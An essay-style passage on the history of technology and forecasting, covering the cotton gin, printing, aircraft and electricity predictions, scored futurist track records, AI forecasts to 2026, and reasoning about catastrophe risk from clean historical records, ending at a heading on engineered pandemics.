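The historian David Edgerton thinks both sides of this debate pay too much attention to new inventions. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he argues that historians should study the technologies people used, most of which were old at the time. The German army, famous for its tanks, invaded the Soviet Union with more than 600,000 horses. In 2000 the world made more than twice as many bicycles as cars.

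Wide use doesn't prove importance either, so Edgerton also asks what people would have used instead, much as Fogel did for the railways. Germany's V-2 rocket was a great technical achievement, but Germany could have built thousands of fighter aircraft with the same resources. More forced labourers died making the rockets than people were killed in the attacks. A timeline of inventions would include the V-2 as a step towards space travel, but as a weapon it was probably worse for Germany than the alternatives.

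This is a useful correction to the argument from history, which usually relies on a list of famous inventions. Such lists rarely include turnpike roads, although they were worth far more to Britain in 1815 than steam engines were in 1800. Old technologies also stay available longer than the lists suggest, which gives people more choice.

But judging a technology by how much people use it can mislead too. Hardly anyone now gets a smallpox vaccination, because vaccination eradicated the disease. Edgerton's question about alternatives is the better test, though it works less well for a technology like the computer, which has no real substitute for some jobs.

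### Momentum and competition

Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, argued that the balance between choice and determinism changes as a technology ages. People can shape a young technology fairly easily. Later it acquires what Hughes called technological momentum, as companies invest in equipment, engineers build careers on it and customers come to depend on it.

A 1969 article by Hughes describes how earlier investments influenced later decisions at the German chemical company BASF. Before the First World War, its engineers learned to make ammonia, a raw material for fertiliser and explosives, under very high pressure. After the war, the company had expensive plants and skilled staff with too little to do, so it used the same methods to make methanol and then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s, imported petrol was much cheaper. IG Farben, which BASF had joined, had invested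 too much to give up easily, and in December 1933 it agreed to expand production for the Nazi government in return for a guaranteed price. Managers still had a choice, but earlier decisions had made it much more attractive to keep producing petrol from coal.

If Hughes is right, the best time to prevent harm is early, when people know least about what it will be. White (1974), in *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian*, gives the example of brandy, which doctors at Salerno in Italy first distilled as a medicine in the twelfth century. Medieval writers recommended it for headaches, worms and grey hair. Once apothecaries could make spirits cheaply, drunkenness became a serious public problem, and Frankfurt issued five decrees against it between 1361 and 1487, apparently without success.

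The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a different mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), in which the pressure to adopt an invention comes from competition rather than from the invention itself. Countries and companies that reject a technology may lose wars or customers to those that adopt it, and then have to copy their rivals or risk disappearing. Dafoe expects determinism to hold better over centuries and across the whole world than over ten years in one town, where people usually have more room to choose.

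Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that governments speed up the adoption of new technologies because they fear attack or coercion by other countries. They found some evidence for this in two centuries of data, in which countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states.

Competition can spread a technology that makes everyone worse off. Suppose two countries are deciding whether to adopt a new weapon. The table gives hypothetical scores for how well each country does, with country A's score first.

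| | B declines | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A declines | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| A adopts | 12, 2 | 7, 7 |

A does better by adopting the technology whatever B does. A gets 12 instead of 10 if B doesn't adopt, and 7 instead of 2 if B does. B faces the same choice, so both adopt and get 7, although each would have had 10 if neither had adopted. Fogel warned against judging a technology's value by how quickly it spread, and in a case like this even universal adoption doesn't show that the technology did any good.

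Many technologies don't fit this pattern. A country with electricity becomes richer without necessarily harming its neighbours, so competition pushes others towards something they would want anyway. Farming may be closer to the case in the table, because a valley of 1,000 farmers could drive out 100 hunter-gatherers even if each farmer had less to eat than a hunter-gatherer.

### The cotton gin

The cotton gin is a hard test for all these positions because its effects were enormous and many were terrible. In the early 1790s, farmers in the inland American South could grow short-staple cotton, but its seeds clung so tightly that one person needed about a day to clean a pound by hand. Eli Whitney's 1793 gin pulled the fibres through slots too narrow for the seeds and let one person clean about 50 pounds a day.

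American cotton production rose from about 3,000 bales in 1790 to roughly 4 million in 1860. Over the same period the number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 to nearly 4 million. Slaveholders and traders forced about a million of them to move from the older slave states to the new cotton lands, and often separated them from their families.

Determinists are right that the cotton gin mattered. Without some way to clean short-staple cotton cheaply, planters could not have sold nearly as much of it, and slavery would probably have spread more slowly. Heilbroner notes that slave labour generally discourages the use of machinery, but the gin encouraged slavery because faster cleaning made forced labour in the fields more profitable.

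Whitney, on the other hand, was replaceable. Roller gins already cleaned long-staple cotton, which has looser seeds. Southern mechanics copied Whitney's machine so freely that the patent earned little. In 1796 Hodgen Holmes patented a version with saw-toothed discs, which became the standard design.

Edgerton's approach also reveals causes that the usual story leaves out. Once gins could clean cotton quickly, picking it became the main limit on output. The economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found that the amount an enslaved person picked per day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862, which they attribute mostly to new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick. The historian Edward Baptist attributes it to torture, which overseers used to enforce rising quotas. Both could have contributed, since planters with easier-to-pick cotton could still use violence to take all the benefit.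 Either way, the gin was only one cause of the boom, along with plant breeding, violence and demand from British mills.

The gin didn't make slavery necessary for growing cotton. After the Civil War ended slavery in 1865, farmers kept using gins, and the 1879 harvest was larger than the 1859 one. The new system was still unfair, since many freed people became sharecroppers who were permanently in debt to landowners. As with the stirrup, people decided how to use what the machine made possible.

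They had more freedom to decide early on, as Hughes would expect. In 1784 Thomas Jefferson proposed banning slavery in all the western territories after 1800, and Congress rejected the ban by one state's vote. A motion to keep slavery out of the Mississippi Territory won only 12 votes in 1798. By 1860 slaveholders valued the people they owned at about $3 billion, more than all the country's railways and factories combined, and ending slavery took a war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers. We can't know whether Jefferson's ban would have survived once cotton became so profitable.

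Competition explains why nearly every cotton planter used a gin, but it explains less about why they used enslaved labour. A planter who paid wages would have struggled against neighbours who didn't, but only because the law allowed those neighbours to own people. North of the Ohio River, where Congress had banned slavery in 1787, farmers mostly competed without it.

### Who has the power to benefit

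In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use the cotton gin to argue that better technology does not automatically help workers. They think workers benefit when a technology makes an additional worker more valuable to employers and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains.

The cotton gin made field workers more valuable. Because enslaved workers could not threaten to leave for a planter who paid more, the extra value went into their sale price. The price of an enslaved young man in New Orleans roughly tripled between 1800 and 1860, and the money went to slaveholders. Acemoglu and Johnson see a milder form of the same problem in Engels' pause, when British workers had few rights to organise.

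Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that powerful people steer which technologies get developed. The cotton gin is excellent evidence that power affects who benefits from a technology once it exists, but it is weaker evidence of steering, because the same machine would have been useful to farmers who employed free workers. Some of their other cases support steering better, such as employers choosing machines that monitor or replace workers over ones that make them more skilled.

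Whether the gin was a net benefit therefore depends on the laws we assume. It gave people around the world cheaper clothes, and if free farmers had used it, it would very likely have been better than no gin. But Americans used it on plantations worked by enslaved people, and used that way it may well have done more harm than good.

### Printing and useful knowledge

Printing is a better case for determinists. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by about 1450, and presses spread from there. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar found that cities with a press by 1500 grew about 60 per cent faster over the next century than similar cities without one. To check that printers had not just picked promising cities, Dittmar used distance from Mainz, which affected when a city got a press but otherwise had little to do with its prospects. Jared Rubin used the same method and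 found that early printing also made cities more likely to become Protestant.

But printing did not have these effects everywhere. Koreans were printing with metal type by 1377 without a comparable upheaval, probably because the government and monasteries did most of the printing and the script needed thousands of characters. Martin Luther also needed princes to protect him. Printers worked for whoever paid them, and the books they spread included witch-hunting manuals.

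Gutenberg's press depended on other inventions too. A large Bible on parchment took the skins of 200 to 300 animals. White argues that the spinning wheel made linen cheaper, so people used more of it and threw away more rags, which were the best material for paper. Once paper was cheap, copying by hand became the largest cost of a book, so people had good reason to look for a mechanical method.

The economic historian Mokyr sees this accumulation of what he calls useful knowledge as the real source of progress. He distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. In 1810, the French confectioner Nicolas Appert published a way to preserve food in sealed, heated jars, half a century before Louis Pasteur explained that heat kills microbes. Until people knew why Appert's method worked, they couldn't improve it systematically. Mokyr argues that earlier bursts of invention faded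 because people understood so little about their techniques, and that growth lasted after 1800 because science and engineering increasingly supported each other.

On this account, the people who wrote down, tested and shared what they knew deserve more credit than any machine. If so, it is also harder to advance some technologies without enabling others, because the same knowledge can serve very different purposes. BASF's high-pressure chemistry, for example, produced both fertiliser and explosives.

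### Credit and blame

When inventions depend on one another, it is hard to say how much good each one did. A counterfactual calculation estimates what would be lost if one thing were removed. The table applies this calculation to the telephone and the cotton industry, giving each a hypothetical value of 100. The cotton calculation assumes that the industry needed both the gin and mechanical spinning.

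| | With both | Without the first | Without the second | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell and Gray | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| The gin and spinning machines | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can't add up the net benefits of separate inventions to find out how much good technology as a whole has done. Bell and Gray each get a score of zero, although the telephone was worth 100, because either would have invented it without the other. The cotton gin and spinning machines each get 100, although the whole industry was worth only 100, because it needed both. A list of triumphs may therefore count the same gains several times. Similarly, Fogel's finding that America could have managed without railways doesn't mean it could have managed without railways, canals and wagons.

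Blame works the same way. If slavery could not have spread so far without both the gin and laws that let people own other people, then both caused that harm, and the gin's part doesn't excuse the lawmakers. It is more useful to ask which cause people could have removed. Someone else would soon have invented the gin, but Congress had a real chance in the 1780s and 1790s to keep slavery out of new territories.

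### Whether a society can decline a technology

Strict determinism implies that trying to refuse a harmful technology is futile, and some failed attempts support that view. The Church banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139, but White notes that the ban was unenforceable because people at war saw any enemy as enough of an infidel to justify using them.

Other societies have declined a technology for a long time. Muslim rulers let their Christian and Jewish subjects run presses for their own communities, but the first press printing in Turkish opened only in the 1720s. White thought this avoidance was deliberate and suspected that Muslim leaders feared what cheap books would do to an elite society. He admitted that nobody had studied what those leaders said about printing. Later historians have found little firm evidence of outright bans, and weak demand may explain part of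 the delay. The delay probably harmed readers a great deal, so declining a technology is not always a success.

Japan is a better example of declining a weapon. Its gunsmiths began making large numbers of firearms soon after Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543. The Tokugawa rulers, who took power around 1600, restricted gun-making, and guns played little part in Japanese warfare for more than two centuries. This was largely because Japan was at peace, though villagers still kept guns for hunting. Japan rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853, as Dafoe's mechanism predicts, because it could do without modern guns only while it had no dangerous rivals.

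Governments can also change the terms of competition. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and aerosols that destroy the ozone layer. They also agreed to restrict trade in these gases with countries that did not join. This was an easier case than most because only a few companies made most of the gases and substitutes were already being developed.

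In the table of two countries and a weapon, a penalty that cut the payoff for adopting alone from 12 to 9 would have a similar effect. If B declined, A would now do better to decline as well, because 10 is more than 9. But A would still adopt if it expected B to, because 7 is more than 2. So even with the penalty, each country would keep to the agreement only if it were fairly confident that the other would too.

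## What people predicted and what happened

Whether a society tries to reject a technology depends largely on what people expect it to do. Some famous fears were exaggerated, which fits the assumption in the argument from history that people have usually expected too much harm. But other fears were justified, and many hopes were as mistaken as the exaggerated fears.

### Aircraft and the end of war

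In a letter of June 1917, reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *Flight's Future*, Orville Wright recalled that he and his brother Wilbur had expected the airplane to "make further wars practically impossible". They thought pilots would see every army's movements, so no country could win by surprise, and no government would start a war it could win only by wearing out an equal enemy.

The military part of this prediction was largely right. By 1917 each side could watch the other from the air, and the war had become a deadlock, although machine guns and artillery contributed more to that than aircraft did. But governments had gone to war anyway. In an April 1917 interview described by HistoryNet, Orville still expected aircraft to help end war, because governments would now know what to expect. The next world war began 22 years later, and its bombing killed more than a million people. Orville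 said of the hope for peace, "But we were wrong", according to *Orville Wright*, a collection of quotations, which takes the remarks from David McCullough's 2015 biography of the brothers. He didn't regret the invention, and compared it to fire.

The Wright brothers underestimated the airplane. Wilbur said in 1909 that no airship would ever fly from New York to Paris, because no engine could run for the four days it would take. Charles Lindbergh made the flight in 1927 in less than 34 hours. Orville expected aircraft to carry people who were in a hurry, but not to provide mass transport. He also thought people would soon go flying on Sunday afternoons as they went for drives, but fewer than 1 in 500 Americans fly for sport, according to the University of Houston's *Orville Wright and Flight*. Wilbur was more accurate when he said that the eventual use of aircraft was "probably what we can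 least predict".

Many Americans were more hopeful than the Wrights. The historian Joseph Corn calls their enthusiasm "the winged gospel", a phrase from the newspapers of the time. In the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Winged Gospel*, he describes believers who expected aircraft to bring peace and equality for women and black Americans, and expected every family to have a plane. In 1933 a government official, Eugene Vidal, promised a small metal plane for $700, about the price of a Pontiac car. Corn recalls in an interview with Gerber, in *The best books on Aviation History*, that when a women's magazine asked readers around the end of the Second World War whether they expected to own a plane, more than 30 per cent said yes. Fewer than 1 per cent of Americans ever owned one. Enthusiasts were right that flying would become ordinary, but it did so through airlines, which have brought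 mass tourism to places once hard to reach.

The British were more afraid of aircraft. Airminded's *Winged gospels* cites Corn's finding that London newspapers were discussing invasion by air in 1908, a year before anyone flew a plane across the Channel. In 1937 British officials estimated that 60 days of bombing could kill 600,000 people. Bombing killed about 60,000 people in Britain during the whole war, a tenth of the estimate. But the people who feared bombing were much closer to the truth than those who thought aircraft would end war. The fear also led the government to evacuate about 1.5 million people, mostly children and mothers, from the cities in September 1939, which probably saved some of their lives.

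### Electric light and power

In October 1878 Thomas Edison announced an electric lamp soft enough for the home. *Electrical futures past* (Gooday, 2005) reports that gas shares fell so sharply that investors lost fortunes. The investors who sold were right that electricity would replace gaslight, but they sold far too early. Edison's lighting reached its first customers only in 1882 and cost much more than gas, which remained a serious competitor into the next century.

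While the public waited for his electric lamp, Edison defended himself with an argument from history. He wrote in 1880 that eminent scientists had called ocean steamships and undersea telegraph cables impossible until the day they worked. He was right about the lamp, but an inventor whose machine will never work could make the same argument.

Other predictions mixed good guesses with bad ones. In 1890 the American writer Park Benjamin forecast wireless telephones, instant photography across continents, and a way to telegraph smells to doctors. In an 1892 article, the British scientist William Crookes suggested that wireless telegraphy was close, and Guglielmo Marconi was demonstrating it four years later. Crookes also hoped in the article that electricity could make rain fall only at night. Predictions about society were less accurate. In his best-selling 1888 novel, Edward Bellamy imagined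 the year 2000 with electricity in every home and no poverty or war. The British engineer James Gordon thought electricity would make most manual labour unnecessary.

Edison predicted in 1912 that electricity would free women from most housework, according to Rutgers' *Edison's Speculations on the Future*. Washing machines later saved hours on the same load of laundry. But the sociologist Joann Vanek found in 1974 that American women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. Families had begun to wash clothes more often and to expect cleaner homes.

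Some fears about electricity were well founded. In October 1889 a lineman, John Feeks, died in a tangle of wires above a Manhattan street while a crowd watched. The city had workers cut down dangerous wires, and companies moved their lines underground. Edison, whose company sold direct current, wrongly argued that alternating current was too dangerous to allow at all. Power grids around the world now use it. Few people on either side foresaw that smoke from power stations would kill infants in places where most homes already had electricity.

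### Ricardo and Keynes on machines and work

The economist David Ricardo at first thought that machinery benefited everyone, apart from some inconvenience while workers changed jobs. He withdrew this opinion in 1821, in a new chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy*, and gave an example of how a machine could hurt workers without making its owner poorer.

An employer has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and equipment and £13,000 for wages. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year, half of them build a machine worth £7,500 and the other half produce £7,500 of goods. The employer spends the usual £2,000 profit and has £5,500 left for wages. The employer's capital is still £20,000 (£7,000 + £7,500 + £5,500), but it can now pay fewer than half as many workers.

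Ricardo was right that machinery could reduce demand for labour, and the handloom weavers and croppers suffered badly. But the fall did not spread to the whole economy. Britain's workforce roughly doubled between 1801 and 1851, and average real wages rose strongly after 1830. Ricardo had allowed for this, expecting cheaper goods to help owners save more and hire again. He could hardly have foreseen where many of the new jobs would be, because he died in 1823, two years before the first public steam railway opened. He wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour, and only people who owned capital could buy anything. That prediction remains untested, because machines have never been able to do all the work.

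In 1930 John Maynard Keynes used the term "technological unemployment" for job losses that occur when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it would be temporary. Unemployment soared in the next few years, but mainly because of the Depression. In the long run, rich countries found work for most people who wanted it, including millions of women who entered paid work, so Keynes was right on this point.

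Keynes also predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a century, which requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. By the late 2010s, income per person in Britain and the United States had already risen four- to sixfold. The forecast was excellent, especially since he made it during a slump and a world war followed, which he had explicitly assumed would not happen.

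But Keynes expected people to use their wealth to work only about 15 hours a week. British full-time workers averaged about 47 hours around 1930 and now average about 37. They could afford to work much less, since someone who earns five times as much per hour as in 1930 and works 15 hours instead of 47 still has 1.6 times the old income. People chose more goods and services instead, or had jobs that didn't offer such short hours. They took much of their extra leisure as longer education and retirement.

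### Scoring whole records

A writer can make past forecasters look brilliant or foolish by choosing which predictions to quote. A fairer test is to choose the forecasters first and then grade all their predictions.

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) assesses predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. Karnofsky chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for being right. Arb Research, a consultancy, searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and hired people to help grade them. Karnofsky counted those about events at least 30 years ahead. Most had no date, so Arb usually had to assume one.

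| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the ambiguous | Right, counting the ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky considers this a decent record for casual predictions. Asimov's were especially impressive. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens, though he also expected ground vehicles to hover. Heinlein got only 1 of 17 difficult predictions right.

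The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict when he graded people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He counted a prediction as right only if it was true as written, and he did not score vague ones. Patrick Dixon did best, with 10 per cent right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7 per cent on a list of predictions that an admirer had cited as 86 per cent correct, and the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent. Luu found that these futurists tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they hardly understood. Some people with deep technical knowledge did much better, including Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, but this comparison is weaker because Luu chose them from memory.

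Luu also objects that Karnofsky left out near misses and that Arb marked some vague statements as right. The last column of the table corrects for the first problem as harshly as possible, and all three writers still did far better than Luu's futurists. So most of the disagreement must come from whom each side chose to assess and how strictly each side read the predictions.

The percentage of predictions that came true is also hard to interpret unless we know how hard they were. The economist Bryan Caplan has reported winning 23 public bets out of 23, mostly by betting that something dramatic would not happen. We also need to know how confident the forecasters were. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two of the most respected professional futurists, published a book of forecasts for the year 2000. About 45 per cent came true, according to a 2002 assessment that Karnofsky cites. That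 is respectable for a 33-year forecast, but in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Muehlhauser says he thinks Kahn and Wiener were claiming to be 90 to 95 per cent sure.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

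Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it. Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

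Progress sped up in 2024, and many of these predictions were too low because forecasters expected it to slow down again. Todd's results are strong evidence that people misjudged this period, but weaker evidence that they will always expect too little, since many of the misses share a cause.

The boldest predictions have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most publicized claims. By August it had settled five, and the only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included a prediction that radiologists would be obsolete. This is compatible with Todd's finding, because the claims that attract the most attention are usually more extreme than most forecasters' expectations.

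### Why foolish alarms are easier to remember

People who argue from history usually quote the silly warnings, which make good anecdotes, rather than starting from a complete list. The physiologist Yandell Henderson, who is much less famous than the Luddites, warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed that it was poisoning people. That is roughly what happened, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

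A correct warning can also look like a false alarm because people acted on it. Suppose 50 of 100 warnings about new technologies are justified, and people prevent the harm in 30 of those cases. Someone who looks only at the 20 harms that happened will conclude that 80 warnings were false alarms, when only 50 were. The treaty to protect the ozone layer, for example, prevented most of the damage that scientists had predicted.

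When people take precautions and a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it is often impossible to tell whether the precautions prevented it. Before 2000, programmers spent years fixing software that stored only the last two digits of the year, and little went wrong. But little also went wrong in countries that had done much less, so some of the alarm was probably excessive.

### Capabilities and social effects

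Forecasters seem to be better at predicting what technology will be able to do than how it will change society. Arb labelled each prediction as purely about technology or about how technology interacts with the economy or culture. The three science-fiction writers got 51 per cent of their settled predictions about technology right (110 of 216), compared with 35 per cent of the others (61 of 173). All three did worse on the second group. The size of the gap is uncertain because Clarke made most of the predictions and the two groups may not have been equally difficult.

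*Futurism's Track Record* reaches a similar conclusion from a wider but less systematic reading of old predictions. In its assessment, futurists were fairly good at foreseeing what would become feasible, though they often expected it too soon, and had little ability to predict long-term social consequences. Social consequences are probably harder to predict partly because they depend on laws, prices and what people want, as well as on what physics and engineering allow. Keynes, for example, could extrapolate economic growth but had to guess how people would use their higher incomes.

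AI since 2024 looks like an exception, because most forecasters underestimated its capabilities but correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet. However, the economy usually doesn't change much within 18 months, so correctly predicting that it won't is poor evidence that someone can predict when it will.

Forecasts are least reliable about social effects, which largely determine whether a technology is a net benefit. Neither past fears about aircraft and machinery nor the failed hope that aircraft would end war is a good reason to dismiss fears or hopes about AGI.

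## What a good track record cannot show about catastrophe

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar listed 24 transformative technologies, and none of them has ended civilisation. People who argue from history can cite this record, but 24 cases are too few to rule out a substantial risk of catastrophe.

### What 24 successes can rule out

Suppose that every transformative technology has the same chance p of ending civilisation, and that each outcome is independent of the others. The chance that 24 in a row do no such harm is (1 − p)²⁴. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

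(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/24) = 0.883

p = 0.117, or about 12 per cent

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule gives an estimate instead of an upper bound. It starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s disasters in n cases, the chance of a disaster in the next case is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). With no disasters in 24 cases, that is 1 ÷ 26, or about 4 per cent.

The true risk could be far lower than either figure, but we can't tell from the count alone. Bringing the upper bound below 1 per cent would take about 300 technologies without a disaster. If the risk from each technology were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no disasters in 24 cases would be 79 per cent, compared with 98 per cent if the risk were 0.1 per cent. The record therefore hardly helps us to tell a 1 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent risk.

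The cases also differ in how much harm they could do. Nobody could have ended civilisation with the wheel, and we know this from what wheels can do, not from counting technologies. If only 3 of the 24 could have caused such a disaster, the upper bound rises to 63 per cent and Laplace's estimate to 20 per cent. It is also doubtful that the cases are independent, since one technology can make another more dangerous, as computers may do for biotechnology. Some of the outcomes aren't final either, because people could still misuse biotechnology.

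### Histories that nobody survives to record

If a technology had ended civilisation, nobody would be here to include it in the historical record. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this selection effect makes the past look safer than it was. The paper is mainly about natural hazards such as supervolcanoes.

If 1,000 planets each had a 50 per cent chance of a huge eruption in a given period, about 500 would have one. If life survived such an eruption one time in ten, it would remain on 50 of those planets, along with the 500 that had no eruption. Only 50 of the 550 planets with surviving life, or 9 per cent, would have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 5.5 times as high. If life could never survive an eruption, no planet with surviving life would have one in its past, however common eruptions were. For events like that, Ćirković and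 colleagues conclude, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders were safe because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon with even more energy for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. On the anthropic shadow view, this record is no evidence of safety, because we would not be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed.

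Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this reasoning leaves out important evidence. Life rarely lasts long on dangerous planets, so its long survival here suggests that Earth is not dangerous.

Suppose a survivor finds 2 eruptions in 20 periods and wants to know whether the chance per period is 10 or 50 per cent. The table shows how likely that record is in each case.

| | If the chance is 10% | If the chance is 50% |
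|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 eruptions in 20 periods | 28.5% | 0.018% |
| Life survives both | 1% | 1% |
| Both of these happen | 0.285% | 0.00018% |

The record favours 10 per cent, the frequency the survivor observed, by about 1,600 to 1. Taking survival into account reduces both probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Thomas also imagines a Martian called Jill, whose existence doesn't depend on what happens on Earth. Jill could study the Earth's eruptions and estimate their frequency in the ordinary way, and an Earthling with the same evidence should reach the same answer.

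This reply seems right, although, as Thomas acknowledges, it relies on a disputed principle about when people should match their confidence to known chances. If the reply is right, a clean record is evidence of safety. But the 12 per cent bound already depends on that assumption, so the reply doesn't lower it.

Listing famous technologies after seeing how they turned out also introduces a more ordinary selection effect. Suppose, by analogy, that someone finds ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. We learn little about the diet from this, because anyone it failed to protect is missing from the group. We would learn much more by following ten young people on the diet and seeing them all reach 100.

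### Near misses and slow disasters

A history without a final catastrophe can still include near misses. In January 1961 an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons-safety supervisor later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped signalling charges around a Soviet submarine. Its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo until another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, dissuaded him. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The system's satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

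Suppose, with invented odds, that there have been five incidents as serious as Petrov's since 1945, each with a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. The chance of getting through all five is 59 per cent, so our survival would not be very surprising. But the same odds imply a risk of about 0.6 per cent a year, or 46 per cent over a century. If each incident had only a 1 per cent chance of starting a war, the risk over a century would be about 6 per cent.

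We learn more from near misses than from the absence of nuclear war, but people disagree about whether luck or safeguards and sensible officers prevented disaster. Governments may also be keeping other incidents secret, and it is uncertain whether a nuclear war would end civilisation.

Leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons did harm slowly enough for people to correct the mistake. The American engineer Thomas Midgley played a leading part in developing both. He discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. By 1925, when Yandell Henderson warned against it, more than a dozen workers who made the additive had died. But the United States did not begin to cut the lead in petrol until the 1970s. The average blood lead level of American children under six then fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–80 to less than 4 in 1988–91.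 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

Midgley's team developed chlorofluorocarbons around 1928 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants. Nobody realised chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer until 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen to the gases in the upper atmosphere. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. Paul Newman and colleagues calculated in 2009 that, without controls, the world would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065.

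Luck played a part here too. The chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone almost 100 times as effectively as chlorine, atom for atom. If industry had made its refrigerants with bromine instead of chlorine, he thought, the ozone hole would have been global and year-round by the 1970s, probably before scientists could identify the cause.

These cases are good evidence that societies can correct a harm that builds up over decades, although millions of people may suffer first. They are much weaker evidence about a harm that arrives quickly or that nobody can reverse.

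### Whether faster progress brings the end closer

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks such dangers expose a gap in the usual case for speeding up progress. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), which he wrote for that research organisation, sets out the argument. In steps, it runs:

1. Quality of life has tended to rise as science, technology and institutions have improved.
2. If every kind of progress moved forward by a year, people would reach each level of quality a year sooner.
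3. Humanity will come to an end one day.
4. If the date of the end is fixed, moving progress forward replaces a year at today's quality with an extra year at the final quality, which could be much higher.
5. If the end also comes a year sooner, people lose a year at today's quality and get nothing in return.

Here is a future of only ten years, in which quality of life starts at 1 and rises by 1 each year:

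| | Quality of life in each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 1, 2, 3, … 10 | 55 |
| Speed-up, end date fixed | 2, 3, 4, … 11 | 65 |
| Speed-up, end comes a year sooner | 2, 3, 4, … 10 | 54 |

An asteroid or the death of the sun would end humanity at a fixed time, however fast we progress. But a nuclear war, or a future invention that kills everyone, could come sooner if progress were faster. Ord argues that evidence of past improvements in people's lives can't settle whether speeding up progress is good, because it doesn't show whether progress will also bring forward humanity's end. He doesn't claim that speeding up progress is bad, and progress could still be much better than stagnation.

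One reply is that the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. In the table, speeding up adds 10 if the end date is fixed and subtracts 1 if it isn't, so it is a good bet if the chance of a fixed end is more than 1 in 11. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* makes the related argument that a civilisation that survives until some outside event ends it has probably lasted longer, spread further and governed itself better, so most of the value is in futures where faster progress helps.

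That reply works if speeding up only changes when the end comes. But the same essay concedes that speeding up could also make an early end more likely, and an early end would lose far more than one year. In a future of 10,000 years, most of them at the final quality, one extra year is worth about a ten-thousandth of the whole, so an added extinction risk of 0.01 per cent would cancel that gain.

Discounting can also reverse the result. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the original ten-year future is worth 46.2 and the shortened one 46.5, so speeding up progress is slightly better even though the future is a year shorter. Ord replies that this justifies progress only by caring less about the people who live at the end.

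People alive now also have a strong interest in faster progress. About 60 million people die each year, and a medical advance that comes a year sooner saves some of them. Ord's totals include those lives, but they also count people who may never exist. Someone who gives much more weight to existing people could reasonably accept a shorter future for earlier cures. Skipping the first year might also be good in itself, if farmed animals count heavily enough to make the present bad on balance.

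### Science and engineered pandemics

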